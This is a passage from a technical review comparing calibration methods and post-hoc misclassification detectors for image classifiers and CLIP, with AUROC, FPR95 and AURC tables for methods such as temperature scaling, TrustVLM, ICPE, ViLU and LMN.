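| Label smoothing | 81.89% | 85.30% | 84.45% | 86.01% |

None of the 20 results beats ordinary training, although focal loss nearly matches it on ResNet110. Label smoothing reduced error detection the most, by 6 to 9 percentage points. The drops were smaller on CIFAR-100, where label smoothing lowered the results for ResNet110, WideResNet and DenseNet by about 1 to 2 points and mixup lowered them by less than 1. Error detection also got worse for a smaller ResNet trained on ImageNet, which had an accuracy of 70%.

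Jaeger and colleagues warned that AUROC alone can mislead when training changes which predictions are wrong, but AURC also got worse on CIFAR-10. For ResNet110, AURC (multiplied by 1,000) rose from 9.9 to 15.1 with mixup and to 24.5 with label smoothing. The difference between AURC and excess AURC depends only on accuracy and implies an error rate of about 6% in all three cases, so the harm came from worse ranking.

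Mixup did, however, improve AURC on three of the four CIFAR-100 networks, mainly because it made those classifiers more accurate. Someone who cares only about how many errors remain among the accepted predictions would choose mixup for those three networks, even though it slightly lowered the AUROC of at least two of them.

### Which thresholds suffer, and why

FPR95 shows almost none of this damage. On CIFAR-10, Mixup even improved FPR95 for all four networks. On ResNet110, it fell from 45.0% to 41.2% with Mixup and to 44.8% with label smoothing. The harm must therefore occur at stricter thresholds. From the published AUROC and FPR95, one can estimate that ordinary training let through at most 7.4% of the errors, and label smoothing at least 13.8%, averaged over all thresholds that accept fewer than 95% of the correct predictions. Label smoothing would hardly affect a user who accepts nearly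 every prediction, but a user who accepts only the most confident ones would typically let through at least 1.8 times as many errors.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to lower confidence in correct predictions. They found that mixup and label smoothing improved overall ECE but worsened the ECE of correct predictions. The second result means only that average confidence in correct predictions fell, because their accuracy is always 100% and their ECE is therefore 100% minus their average confidence. Lower confidence can't harm detection if the predictions' ranking by confidence stays the same.

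The more convincing part of their explanation is that these methods erase information about how hard each image is. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, label smoothing gives the correct class of every training image a target of 0.91. Suppose an ordinary network gives an easy dog photograph a confidence of 0.999 and a hard one 0.93. Label smoothing pulls both towards 0.91, so an error with a confidence of 0.91 no longer stands out from either. This would do the most harm at strict thresholds, which rely on easy images having the highest confidence. Focal loss has no such fixed target, and it harmed error detection much less.

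### Training methods that improve both

Zhu and colleagues state that a better ECE doesn't have to mean worse detection. They noticed that AUROC often falls late in training while accuracy is still rising. Stopping early would preserve the AUROC but give up the later gains in accuracy, so they instead tried training methods that find flat minima.

A minimum is flat if small changes to the network's weights barely affect its loss. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that a correct prediction with only a narrow lead over the next class would flip after a small change to the weights, so a network at a flat minimum should give its correct predictions a wide lead. They tested two existing methods for finding flat minima. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several points in training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) finds the small change to the weights that would raise the loss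 most, and trains the network to have a low loss even after that change.

The table compares these methods with the earlier ones for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. It also includes CRL, an older error detection method that trains a network to be more confident about images it has classified correctly more often during training.

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14% | 90.76% |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 86.93% |
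| Focal loss | 1.60% | 90.70% |
| CRL | 1.65% | 92.86% |
| SAM | 1.86% | 93.73% |
| SWA | 1.33% | 93.69% |
| SAM and SWA together | 0.50% | 93.76% |

Every method in the table improved calibration, but AUROC fell with mixup, stayed the same with focal loss, and rose with the other four. Focal loss and CRL had almost the same ECE, yet CRL's AUROC was two points higher. Combining SAM and SWA gave the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC. Both this combination and CRL improved ECE and AUROC for all four networks on both CIFAR datasets. The combination raised AUROC by 1.3 to 3.0 points, and CRL raised it by less in most cases.

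These results show that calibration and detection don't have to conflict, at least at the levels these networks reach. But the two don't always improve together. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, SWA alone improved the AUROC from 87.75% to 89.23% but worsened the ECE from 7.19% to 7.61%.

It is less certain that flatness causes the gains. Averaging could partly explain SWA's gains, since Rabanser and Papernot found that averaging the predictions of several networks improved ranking. But SAM doesn't average anything and did about as well on CIFAR-10, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. In a longer 2024 version of the study, Zhu and colleagues add a theoretical argument for flat minima and report that the method also helps when some classes have far more training images than others.

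None of these methods can be added to a frozen CLIP model, because they all change its weights.

### The argument that calibration helps detection

*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) disagrees with Zhu and colleagues and argues that suitable calibration can improve error detection. Its main concern is underconfidence. If a system sends every prediction with a confidence below 0.8 to an expert, an underconfident model will cause it to send many correct ones, wasting the expert's time. This is a real problem when the threshold is fixed in advance. But lowering the threshold would also reduce the problem, without changing how the model ranks its predictions.

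Their calibration method starts from an ordinary temperature $T$ and adjusts it for each class. They measure how far confidence exceeds accuracy for each class $k$, and scale the results to give a score $m_k$, which is positive for overconfident classes and negative for underconfident ones. The temperature for the class is then

$$T_k = T\,(1+\gamma\, m_k),$$

where they tune $\gamma$ between −1 and 1. Dividing the logits of different classes by different numbers is a restricted form of vector scaling, so it can change the predicted labels. It seems to have changed very few, since accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet, moved only from 64.8% to 64.9%.

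The new method, which uses class-specific temperatures, calibrated well. For SwinT, a vision transformer that was underconfident on 86% of the ImageNet classes, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.7% to 2.1%, and the new method lowered it to 1.4%. For EfficientNet, temperature scaling lowered the ECE only from 14.5% to 14.4%, while the new method lowered it to 1.4%. The temperature scaling result for EfficientNet looks suspicious, because the model was underconfident on 90% of the classes and a temperature below 1 should have corrected much of that. Part of the new method's advantage may therefore come from a poorly fitted baseline temperature.

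Ao and colleagues tested error detection using a ResNet50 on Tiny-ImageNet. They ranked its predictions by entropy, removed the most uncertain ones, and plotted the accuracy of the rest. Only temperature scaling and their method beat the uncalibrated network. Their method did better than temperature scaling mainly when they removed between 15% and 40% of the images. The network trained with label smoothing was the most accurate on the full test set, at 65.5%, but it fell behind once they removed 5%.

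Ao and colleagues' results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues more than the debate suggests. In both studies, label smoothing and other calibration methods applied during training made error detection worse. The studies differ only on temperature scaling, where Zhu and colleagues found slight harm and Ao and colleagues found a benefit. The size of that benefit is unclear, because Ao and colleagues show it only as curves for one network on one dataset, with no AUROC or AURC. They also ranked predictions by entropy, which depends on all the class probabilities, so their result may not hold for MSP.

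Their ImageNet curves offer some further support. Before calibration, SwinT started with the highest accuracy of the plotted models, but ViT, a less underconfident transformer, overtook it once about 15% of the images were removed. With class-specific temperatures, SwinT kept its lead until about 30% were removed. This fits Galil and colleagues' finding that temperature scaling tended to improve ranking when the fitted temperature was below 1, as it normally is for underconfident models.

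### Feature clipping and SCT on CLIP

Huang and colleagues tested two methods on CLIP. One was feature clipping, the calibration method that caps large feature values, and the other was self-calibrated tuning (SCT), a method for detecting images of unknown classes. SCT could be expected to hurt error detection, because Zhu and colleagues found in a 2024 study of ordinary classifiers that many popular methods for detecting unknown classes made misclassifications harder to detect. Those methods left the network underconfident about correctly classified images.

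Huang and colleagues used a CLIP ViT-B/32 model and 16 labelled images per class for calibration. The table shows the AUROC for detecting misclassifications.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | Feature clipping | SCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 76.2% | 74.9% | 75.9% |
| Flowers102 (species) | 86.4% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 65.0% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 78.4% |
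| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 81.3% | 81.6% | 83.7% |
| CUB (bird species) | 80.7% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Average | 77.9% | 78.5% | 79.0% |

Feature clipping raised the average AUROC by 0.6 percentage points. The gain comes entirely from EuroSAT, since the changes on the other five datasets cancel out. SCT raised the average by 1.0 point, mostly because of EuroSAT and MNIST. The smallest differences are probably noise. On DTD's 1,880 test images, for example, an AUROC of 76% has a standard error of about one point.

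Huang and colleagues say these results confirm that calibration fundamentally limits error detection. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it includes only one method designed purely for calibration and the comparison doesn't report ECE, so we can't tell how much better calibrated CLIP became. A small gain in detection could mean that calibration doesn't help, or that feature clipping barely improved calibration on these datasets.

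Feature clipping can also change CLIP's predicted labels, and may well have done so here. On MNIST, AUROC hardly changed, but the AUPR for successes rose from 56.5% to 65.4% and the AUPR for errors fell from 91.9% to 84.3%. AUPR depends on the base rate, so we would expect these shifts if clipping had made CLIP more accurate. The clipped model would then have had a different set of errors to detect, and the change in AUROC would not isolate the effect of better confidence scores.

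The comparison also leaves out plain temperature scaling, which would have avoided this problem.

### Temperature scaling on CLIP

*ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a new error detector for VLMs, tests temperature scaling directly. Its experiments use the same version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, on 13 datasets. One compares CLIP's usual confidence with its confidence after temperature scaling.

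| Dataset | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 88.1% | 90.4% | 68.7% | 55.7% |
| Pets | 87.2% | 89.1% | 59.9% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7% | 83.9% | 67.3% | 68.4% |
| Food101 | 86.4% | 86.9% | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| UCF101 | 84.1% | 84.5% | 68.9% | 69.7% |
| Flowers102 | 86.6% | 86.9% | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Cars | 81.4% | 81.6% | 73.4% | 71.9% |
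| SUN397 | 78.8% | 79.0% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 89.9% | 52.1% | 51.5% |
| ImageNet | 80.8% | 80.7% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| DTD | 77.4% | 76.9% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| Aircraft | 75.7% | 74.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| EuroSAT | 64.1% | 63.0% | 87.6% | 88.1% |

Temperature scaling made little difference overall. Lafon and colleagues report that the average AUROC rose from 81.8% to 82.0% and the average FPR95 fell from 70.6% to 69.5%. Averaging the 13 rows gives slightly larger gains, to 82.1% and 69.1%. About two-thirds of the improvement in FPR95 comes from Caltech101. The gain matters in practice on that dataset, because a user who accepts 95% of the right labels would accept 56% of the wrong ones instead of 69%.

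AUROC rose on eight datasets, stayed the same on one and fell on four. Three of those four are the datasets on which CLIP was right less than half the time: Aircraft (18%), EuroSAT (36%) and DTD (43%). This may be because CLIP is overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on some easy ones, such as Caltech101. The fitted temperature would then be above 1 for the hard tasks, which tends to harm ranking, and below 1 for the easy ones, which tends to help. The comparison doesn't list the fitted temperatures, which would show whether this is right.

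The results from Lafon and colleagues may also help explain why maximum concept matching (MCM) ranked errors badly in the tests by Dong and colleagues. Lafon and colleagues also call their unscaled confidence MCM, but their formula keeps the temperature that CLIP learned in training, which makes it identical to MSP. On Caltech101 and Cars, their AUROCs for this score are close to those that Dong and colleagues found for MSP, and far above those for MCM. This supports the explanation that Dong and colleagues computed MCM at a different temperature. The comparison is inexact because CLIP's accuracy also differed between the two papers, which suggests that the two groups used different versions of the model.

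These effects on CLIP are small compared with other differences between experiments. For the same unmodified ViT-B/32 model on DTD, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 76.2% and Lafon and colleagues 77.4%. This 1.2-point gap, which may come from different test images or prompts, is about twice the average gain from feature clipping and several times the average gain from temperature scaling. Comparing a result from one paper with a baseline from the other could therefore make either method look helpful or harmful.

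Temperature scaling is a reasonable way to get more accurate probabilities from CLIP, and on average it doesn't make errors harder to find. The confidence ranking is worth checking on labelled images before and after scaling, particularly on tasks where CLIP is usually wrong. If detection gets worse, users can keep the original confidence for flagging errors and use the scaled one only where they need a probability.

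## How do dedicated post-hoc detectors work, and how much do they gain?

Dedicated detectors can find many more of CLIP's errors than its own confidence can, because they use information that isn't in the logits. Most get this information from labelled images of the task. Their published gains in AUROC over MSP range from almost nothing to 35 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from the dataset and the number of labelled images, not the design of the detector.

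Scores that only rework the model's outputs don't improve on maximum softmax probability (MSP). DOCTOR combines the probabilities of all the classes into one score. In tests by Dong and colleagues, its AUROC averaged 81.8% over ten datasets, slightly below MSP's 82.2%. Labelled data doesn't help much if the detector still uses only the outputs. Rel-U learns from labelled examples how the classes relate to one another in a model's predictions, and Lafon and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 80.7% for it, compared with 81.8% for MSP.

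### Comparing the image with labelled images

TrustVLM, the detector of Dong and colleagues, checks CLIP's label by comparing the new image with labelled images of the same class. It needs no training and works as follows:

1. For each class, embed a few labelled images (16 by default) with a vision encoder and average the embeddings. The average is the class's prototype.
2. Let CLIP label the new image as usual and record its MSP.
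3. Embed the new image with the same vision encoder and take its cosine similarity with the prototype of the predicted class.
4. Add the two numbers.

With $\hat y$ for the predicted class, $E_x$ for the new image's embedding and $P_{\hat y}$ for the prototype, the score is

$$\kappa(x) = \max_c\, p(c \mid x) + \cos(E_x, P_{\hat y}).$$

Suppose CLIP labels two pictures "dog", each with confidence 0.88, but the second is a drawing of a wolf. If their similarities to the dog prototype are 0.8 and 0.4, adding these to the confidence gives scores of 1.68 and 1.28. A threshold between those scores accepts the first label and flags the second. A threshold on confidence alone could not separate them, because both labels have the same confidence.

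The reason for comparing images with images is the modality gap. CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the embedding space, and some classes are easier to tell apart within the image region. In one example with "dog" and "seaplane", the right class led the wrong one by 0.13 in image-text similarity and by 0.29 in image-image similarity.

The vision encoder can be CLIP's own or a separate one. DINOv2, which learned from images without text or labels, worked best on average. The table shows AUROCs for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, sorted by the gain with DINOv2. The last two columns show CLIP's accuracy and the accuracy of a variant that also uses the prototypes to choose the label.

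| Dataset | MSP | TrustVLM, CLIP's encoder | TrustVLM, DINOv2 | CLIP's accuracy | Accuracy with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 85.91% | 88.69% | 95.05% | 67.4% | 99.1% |
| EuroSAT | 76.39% | 82.90% | 85.48% | 42.1% | 83.6% |
| DTD | 79.81% | 82.52% | 88.55% | 44.4% | 71.6% |
| SUN397 | 77.90% | 80.39% | 83.80% | 62.6% | 72.2% |
| UCF101 | 85.98% | 88.69% | 90.21% | 65.2% | 77.1% |
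| Food101 | 84.51% | 88.34% | 88.52% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| Caltech101 | 86.99% | 86.81% | 90.51% | 93.3% | 97.0% |
| Aircraft | 72.62% | 75.20% | 75.62% | 23.9% | 24.6% |
| Pets | 89.94% | 89.89% | 90.05% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Cars | 81.95% | 83.67% | 82.05% | 65.6% | 65.8% |

With DINOv2, the average AUROC rose from 82.2% to 87.0% and the average FPR95 fell from 70.1% to 54.5%. Prototypes from CLIP's own encoder gave about half of the AUROC gain, so the other half depends on running a second network on every image. On Cars, however, CLIP's own encoder did better, gaining 1.7 points compared with 0.1 for DINOv2.

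Similarity with the prototype had an average AUROC of 77.2% on its own, which is below MSP, but the sum of the two scores beats both. The similarity must therefore detect different errors from MSP. One labeled image per class was enough for the method to beat MSP, and using more than four added little.

Adding the two numbers with equal weight may not be the best way to combine them. The number that varies more between images has more influence on the sum, and how much each varies depends on the encoder and the dataset. A weight fitted on labelled images might therefore improve the score. The similarity also ignores the other prototypes, so an image close to the average dog gets a high score for the label "dog" even if it is closer to the average wolf.

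### Flagging an error or correcting it

TrustVLM*, the variant in the last column of the table, compares each image with every prototype. It turns these similarities into probabilities with a softmax and adds them to CLIP's own probabilities. It then predicts the class with the highest total, so it changes the predicted labels as well as the confidence score.

Compared with TrustVLM, this lowered AUROC on DTD by ten points but more than halved AURC. The table shows what happens to 1,000 DTD images if the threshold accepts 95% of the correct labels. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and FPR95.

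| Method (DINOv2) | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 313 | 422 | 430 | 50% |
| TrustVLM | 88.6% | 269 | 422 | 245 | 37% |
| TrustVLM* | 78.4% | 124 | 680 | 205 | 23% |

TrustVLM* is the worst of the three at ranking its own errors, but it gives the user the most correct labels and the fewest wrong ones. Nearly all of its improvement in AURC over TrustVLM comes from higher accuracy. Ranking the errors perfectly would give an AURC of about 196 with CLIP's original labels and 45 with the corrected ones. TrustVLM is about 73 above its minimum, and TrustVLM* is about 79 above its own.

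Dong and colleagues suggest that AUROC falls because the few remaining errors have scores similar to those of difficult images that the classifier gets right. This is plausible because correcting the labels removes the errors that the prototypes expose most clearly, which are also the ones TrustVLM would have caught most easily.

The results on the ten datasets fit this explanation. TrustVLM's gain in AUROC is largest on the datasets where the prototypes would also have raised accuracy the most (rank correlation 0.93). On EuroSAT, for example, 160 labelled images can either raise AUROC by nine points or double the number of correct predictions. A user who can change the predictions should normally improve them first and then look for the errors that remain.

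Food101 is an exception. The prototypes raised its accuracy by less than half a percentage point but its AUROC by four. The labelled images there are more useful for judging whether a predicted label is right than for choosing a replacement, so they are better used in a detector. A detector is also the only option when the predicted labels can't be changed, as in an audit of a system already in use.

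### Modelling the spread of each class

*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) describes each class by a distribution, which, unlike an average image, shows how much the images of the class vary. The method, ICPE, first compresses each CLIP image embedding to 128 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. It then fits a multivariate Gaussian, with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, to the compressed embeddings of the labelled images in each class $k$.

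For a new image with compressed embedding $z$ and predicted class $\hat c$, ICPE computes the density of every class's Gaussian at $z$ and takes the predicted class's share:

$$s_d = \frac{\mathcal N(z;\mu_{\hat c},\Sigma_{\hat c})}{\sum_k \mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}.$$

The confidence score is the average of $s_d$ and MSP. CLIP's labels don't change.

A one-dimensional example shows why spread matters. Suppose class A has a standard deviation of 2, class B has a standard deviation of 0.5, and an image lies 1.5 away from both means. The image is ordinary for A and very unusual for B, so $s_d$ is 0.94 if CLIP's label is A and 0.06 if it is B. A prototype method would treat the two classes alike.

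The score $s_d$ is the probability that a classifier would give to CLIP's label if it assumed the classes were Gaussian and equally common. ICPE thus trains a second, simple classifier on the labelled images and lowers the score when that classifier disagrees with CLIP. This explains why it does so well on tasks where CLIP is often wrong. The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/32, using each dataset's official training set.

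| Dataset | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ICPE | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ICPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 63.3% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 16.4% |
| DTD | 77.0% | 91.1% | 78.5% | 46.4% |
| Flowers102 | 86.3% | 97.6% | 61.1% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 80.7% | 87.5% | 71.4% | 55.3% |
| Food101 | 87.1% | 92.6% | 63.0% | 34.0% |

On EuroSAT, $s_d$ alone had an AUROC of 98.4%, higher than any score that included MSP. If the second classifier is much more accurate than CLIP, averaging its output with CLIP's confidence can make detection worse.

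A full covariance matrix for 128 numbers has 8,256 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from a few images, so Lin and colleagues also tested a diagonal version that estimates only the 128 variances. On ImageNet, the diagonal version was better below about 400 labelled images per class, though both versions beat the other scores with as few as ten. The diagonal version is the safer default because the full version can do much worse when images are scarce. On DTD, which has fewer than 100 training images per class, the full version's FPR95 with SigLIP was 69%, compared with 25% for the diagonal version.

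The PCA step raised the AUROC of $s_d$ by 8.4 points on Food101 and 5.3 on ImageNet, but lowered it slightly on Flowers102 and DTD. Lin and colleagues call the step crucial because it makes the covariance matrices numerically stable, but these mixed results make "crucial" too strong as a general claim.

On DTD, $s_d$ had an FPR95 of exactly 100% with or without PCA, although its AUROC was at least 87%. This is probably due to tied scores, because in 128 dimensions one class's density can exceed another's by so much that the smaller share rounds to zero. If more than 5% of the correct labels score zero, any threshold that accepts 95% of them accepts every label. Averaging $s_d$ with MSP breaks these ties, which is a good reason to keep MSP in the score.

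Lin and colleagues attribute ICPE's apparently wide lead over TrustVLM to modelling the whole distribution instead of the mean, but their comparison doesn't establish this because the two AUROCs describe different sets of errors. On Flowers102, the labels in their TrustVLM test were 99.0% correct, while the labels ICPE checked were 67.7% correct, so Lin and colleagues appear to have tested TrustVLM*.

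The original TrustVLM is a fairer comparison for ICPE because it keeps CLIP's labels. With ViT-B/16, TrustVLM had AUROCs of 95.1% on Flowers102 and 85.5% on EuroSAT in its own paper, while ICPE had 98.3% and 97.6%, although the data splits differed. Some of ICPE's lead could come from its comparison across all classes, which TrustVLM's score lacks. Replacing each of ICPE's Gaussians with a prototype while keeping that comparison would separate the effect of the Gaussians from the effect of the comparison.

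### Training a network to predict errors

ViLU, a detector by Lafon and colleagues, is a small neural network trained to predict whether CLIP's label is wrong. Its inputs are the image embedding, the text embedding of the predicted class, and a summary of the text embeddings of all the candidate classes. The summary matters because a label is more doubtful if the candidates include a close alternative. In one example, CLIP confidently labels an American Eskimo dog "Siberian husky", and the error is easier to suspect if "American Eskimo dog" is also a candidate.

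Cross-attention produces the summary. It gives each class a weight that depends on the image, and then takes a weighted average of the class texts. With $z_v$ for the image embedding, $t_j$ for the text embedding of class $j$, and $d$ for their length,

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp\left((W_Q z_v)^\top (W_K t_j)/\sqrt d\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left((W_Q z_v)^\top (W_K t_k)/\sqrt d\right)}, \qquad t^\alpha = \sum_j \alpha_j\, W_V t_j.$$

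The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned. The summary has the same length regardless of the number of classes, so the network can accept lists of different sizes. ViLU concatenates the three embeddings and passes them through a multilayer perceptron, which outputs a number $\hat y$ between 0 and 1. A high $\hat y$ means the predicted label is probably wrong.

The training loss is a weighted binary cross-entropy. With $y_i = 1$ if CLIP's label for image $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $B$ images in a batch,

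$$L = -\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl[w\,y_i\ln\hat y_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat y_i)\bigr], \qquad w = \ln\!\left(1+\frac{\text{number right}}{\text{number wrong}}\right).$$

The weight $w$ makes errors count for more when they are rare. CLIP stays frozen and the detector needs only its embeddings, so the detector can work with a model whose weights are not available.

The next table shows results for CLIP ViT-B/32 on 13 datasets, sorted by ViLU's gain over MSP. The image-only predictors are earlier methods, including ConfidNet, that estimate a classifier's loss from the image without using text.

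| Dataset | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, image-only predictors | AUROC, ViLU | FPR95, ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 64.1% | 95.9% | 98.8% | 4.4% |
| DTD | 77.4% | 87.2% | 93.8% | 28.8% |
| Flowers102 | 86.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% | 5.1% |
| UCF101 | 84.1% | 88.6% | 95.9% | 20.9% |
| SUN397 | 78.8% | 76.7% | 88.6% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7% | 80.3% | 91.5% | 35.4% |
| Cars | 81.4% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 46.8% |
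| ImageNet | 80.8% | 78.7% | 89.5% | 47.4% |
| Caltech101 | 88.1% | 89.8% | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 96.6% | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| Food101 | 86.4% | 82.7% | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Pets | 87.2% | 84.1% | 94.4% | 24.5% |
| Aircraft | 75.7% | 74.8% | 81.0% | 71.7% |
| Average | 81.8% | 85.0% | 93.2% | 29.9% |

ViLU had the best AUROC and FPR95 on every dataset, with an average FPR95 of 30%, compared with 71% for MSP. On EuroSAT, CLIP labels about 358 of every 1,000 images correctly. Setting ViLU's threshold to accept 340 of those also lets through 28 wrong labels, while MSP lets through about 560 for the same number of correct ones. But ViLU then leaves the user with labels for only 37% of the images, because a detector can't correct the labels it rejects.

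The image-only predictors did worse than MSP on seven datasets but almost matched ViLU on EuroSAT. EuroSAT has only ten classes, and CLIP may get some kinds of scene wrong nearly every time, so recognizing the scene would be enough to predict the error. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which allow too many possible confusions for that to work. There, a version of ViLU that used only the image had an AUROC of 78.7%. Adding the predicted class's text raised it to 88.8%, and adding the summary of the other classes raised it to 89.5%.

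The summary therefore matters little when the class list is fixed, probably because the network can learn the usual confusions during training. It matters more on CC12M, a collection of captioned images, where the task was to match each image with one of 1,024 captions that changed from batch to batch. Without the summary, ViLU's AUROC there was 88.9%, almost the same as MSP's 88.8%. Adding the summary raised it to 95.2%.

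Lafon and colleagues also compared training objectives for the detector. Training it to predict the classifier's loss as a number, as earlier methods do, gave an AUROC of 84.8% on ImageNet. Training it to predict whether the label was wrong gave 88.6%, and adding the weight $w$ raised this by another 0.9 points.

### Learning a temperature for each image

The lightweight meta network (LMN) of Huang and colleagues also learns from labelled images, but it adjusts the temperature for each image. Given an image $x$, it outputs a positive number $\tau(x)$ and multiplies all of CLIP's logits by it, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of $1/\tau(x)$. The predicted labels stay the same, and the confidence is the MSP of the new logits.

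The network takes as input the logits, the image embedding and the text embedding of the predicted class. A separate linear layer reduces each input, usually to 16 numbers, and a final layer turns the combined result into $\tau(x)$. With 512-dimensional embeddings, the network has between 16,600 and 18,100 weights for four of the six datasets tested. It has about 10,000 for CUB and 69,000 for RESISC45, where the layer widths differ.

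LMN can separate two images even if their logits have the same gaps, because it may give them different multipliers. In the earlier example, CLIP labels both the photograph and the wolf drawing "dog" with confidence 0.88. If both have logits of 27, 25 and 15, a multiplier of 2 raises the photograph's confidence to 0.98, and a multiplier of 0.3 lowers the drawing's to 0.63. As long as one logit is the largest, some multiplier can produce any confidence between $1/K$ and 1, where $K$ is the number of classes. LMN can therefore rank images in any order, but it is limited by how much it can learn from its inputs.

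The training loss combines a penalty based on the target curve $\Psi$ with one that uses all the class probabilities. With $s$ for the confidence, $R$ for the calibration images that CLIP labels correctly and $W$ for those it gets wrong, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\beta}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\phi\Bigl(1-\Psi(s_i),\,-\ln p_{i,y_i}\Bigr) + \frac{1-\beta}{|W|}\sum_{j\in W}\phi\Bigl(\Psi(s_j),\,-\frac1K\sum_k\ln p_{j,k}\Bigr).$$

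The function $\phi$ either adds or multiplies its two inputs, and $\beta$ balances right labels against wrong ones. Huang and colleagues call this a surrogate loss because it replaces fitting the reliability curve directly, which would require stable accuracy estimates in every confidence bin.

For the wolf drawing, with $\phi$ as a sum and $\lambda=0.05$, lowering the multiplier from 1 to 0.3 cuts the penalty from 5.8 to 2.8. Nearly all of the drop comes from the penalty on the class probabilities, because a confidence of 0.63 is still on the high part of the curve. For the correctly labelled photograph, the same change would raise the penalty from 0.13 to 0.52, so the network has to learn features that distinguish the two pictures.

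Huang and colleagues trained both LMN and ViLU themselves, using CLIP ViT-B/32 and 16 labelled images per class. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Dataset | MSP | ViLU | LMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 65.0% | 72.3% | 78.8% |
| MNIST | 81.3% | 87.7% | 91.5% |
| DTD | 76.2% | 76.9% | 80.2% |
| RESISC45 | 77.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| Flowers102 | 86.4% | 87.5% | 88.6% |
| CUB | 80.7% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
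| Average | 77.9% | 80.5% | 83.5% |

LMN had the best result on all six datasets, but EuroSAT and MNIST account for over 70% of its total gain. On CUB, which has 200 species of birds, it gained only 0.5 points, about one standard error for CUB's test set. Even on EuroSAT, a threshold that accepted 90% of the correct labels accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

LMN can also be trained after prompt tuning, but it adds less there. Huang and colleagues split the 16 labelled images per class between learning the prompts and training LMN, and report average AUROC improvements of 1.2% for text prompts and 1.1% for visual prompts. The gains may be smaller partly because each step had fewer images.

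These gains may be hard to reproduce on a new task because LMN's learning rate, $\beta$, layer width, $\lambda$ and choice of $\phi$ all vary between datasets. For example, $\beta$ is 0.4 for MNIST and 0.9 for CUB, and $\phi$ is a product for two datasets and a sum for the other four. A new user would have to choose all five settings from the same small set of labelled images. If the test images influenced any of the published choices, the reported gains would be overstated.

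### Other sources of information

BayesVLM, which Anton Baumann and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates how uncertain CLIP's similarities are. It uses a Laplace approximation, which replaces the trained weights with a Gaussian around them. The Gaussian is wide in directions where changing the weights would barely affect the training loss. Each similarity then has a range of plausible values, and a wide range makes the prediction less certain. Lin and colleagues point out that the method requires access to the loss function and its gradients, which some model providers don't give.

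The results for BayesVLM conflict, and its advantage over MSP is uncertain until someone explains why. Lafon and colleagues found that it beat MSP on 12 of their 13 datasets, with an average AUROC of 84.2%. Lin and colleagues used the same version of CLIP and found it worse than MSP on all five of their datasets. On EuroSAT, its AUROC was 74.3% in Lafon's study and 61.5% in Lin's. Lin's study also reports an accuracy of 30% for BayesVLM on DTD, compared with 43% for plain CLIP, so BayesVLM's predictions differed from plain CLIP's and it had a different set of errors to detect.

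FSMisD (2025), by Fanhu Zeng and colleagues, detects misclassifications with prompts learned from a few labelled images. Learning prompts changes the text embeddings and can change the labels CLIP predicts, so FSMisD isn't purely post-hoc. Huang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because its code wasn't public. They also argue that it would be hard to combine with a model that already has tuned prompts.

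ORCA (2025) gets its extra information from text. A language model writes many descriptive concepts for each class, and the detector uses them to judge and explain the prediction. Dong and colleagues report an average AUROC over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT of 83.3% for ORCA, 82.2% for MSP and 87.7% for TrustVLM, all with CLIP ViT-B/32. ORCA also raised average accuracy from 63% to 69%, so its AUROC is again measured on a different set of correct and incorrect predictions.

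### Comparing the detectors

Three of the studies allow a cautious comparison because they used the same version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, and got similar AUROCs for MSP.

| Score and labelled images | Flowers102 | EuroSAT | DTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, none | 86.3–86.6% | 63.3–65.0% | 76.2–77.4% |
| ViLU, 16 per class | 87.5% | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| LMN, 16 per class | 88.6% | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| ICPE, official training set | 97.6% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
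| ViLU, in its own paper | 98.7% | 98.8% | 93.8% |

The two ViLU rows differ by 11 to 27 points, far more than ViLU and LMN differ with 16 images per class. The number of labels probably explains the gap on EuroSAT, where 16 images per class is only 160 of the dataset's 27,000 images. Lafon and colleagues describe ViLU as efficient because it overtook MSP on ImageNet with 2.5% of the training data, but that is still about 32,000 images, or 32 per class, twice as many per class as Huang and colleagues used in their tests.

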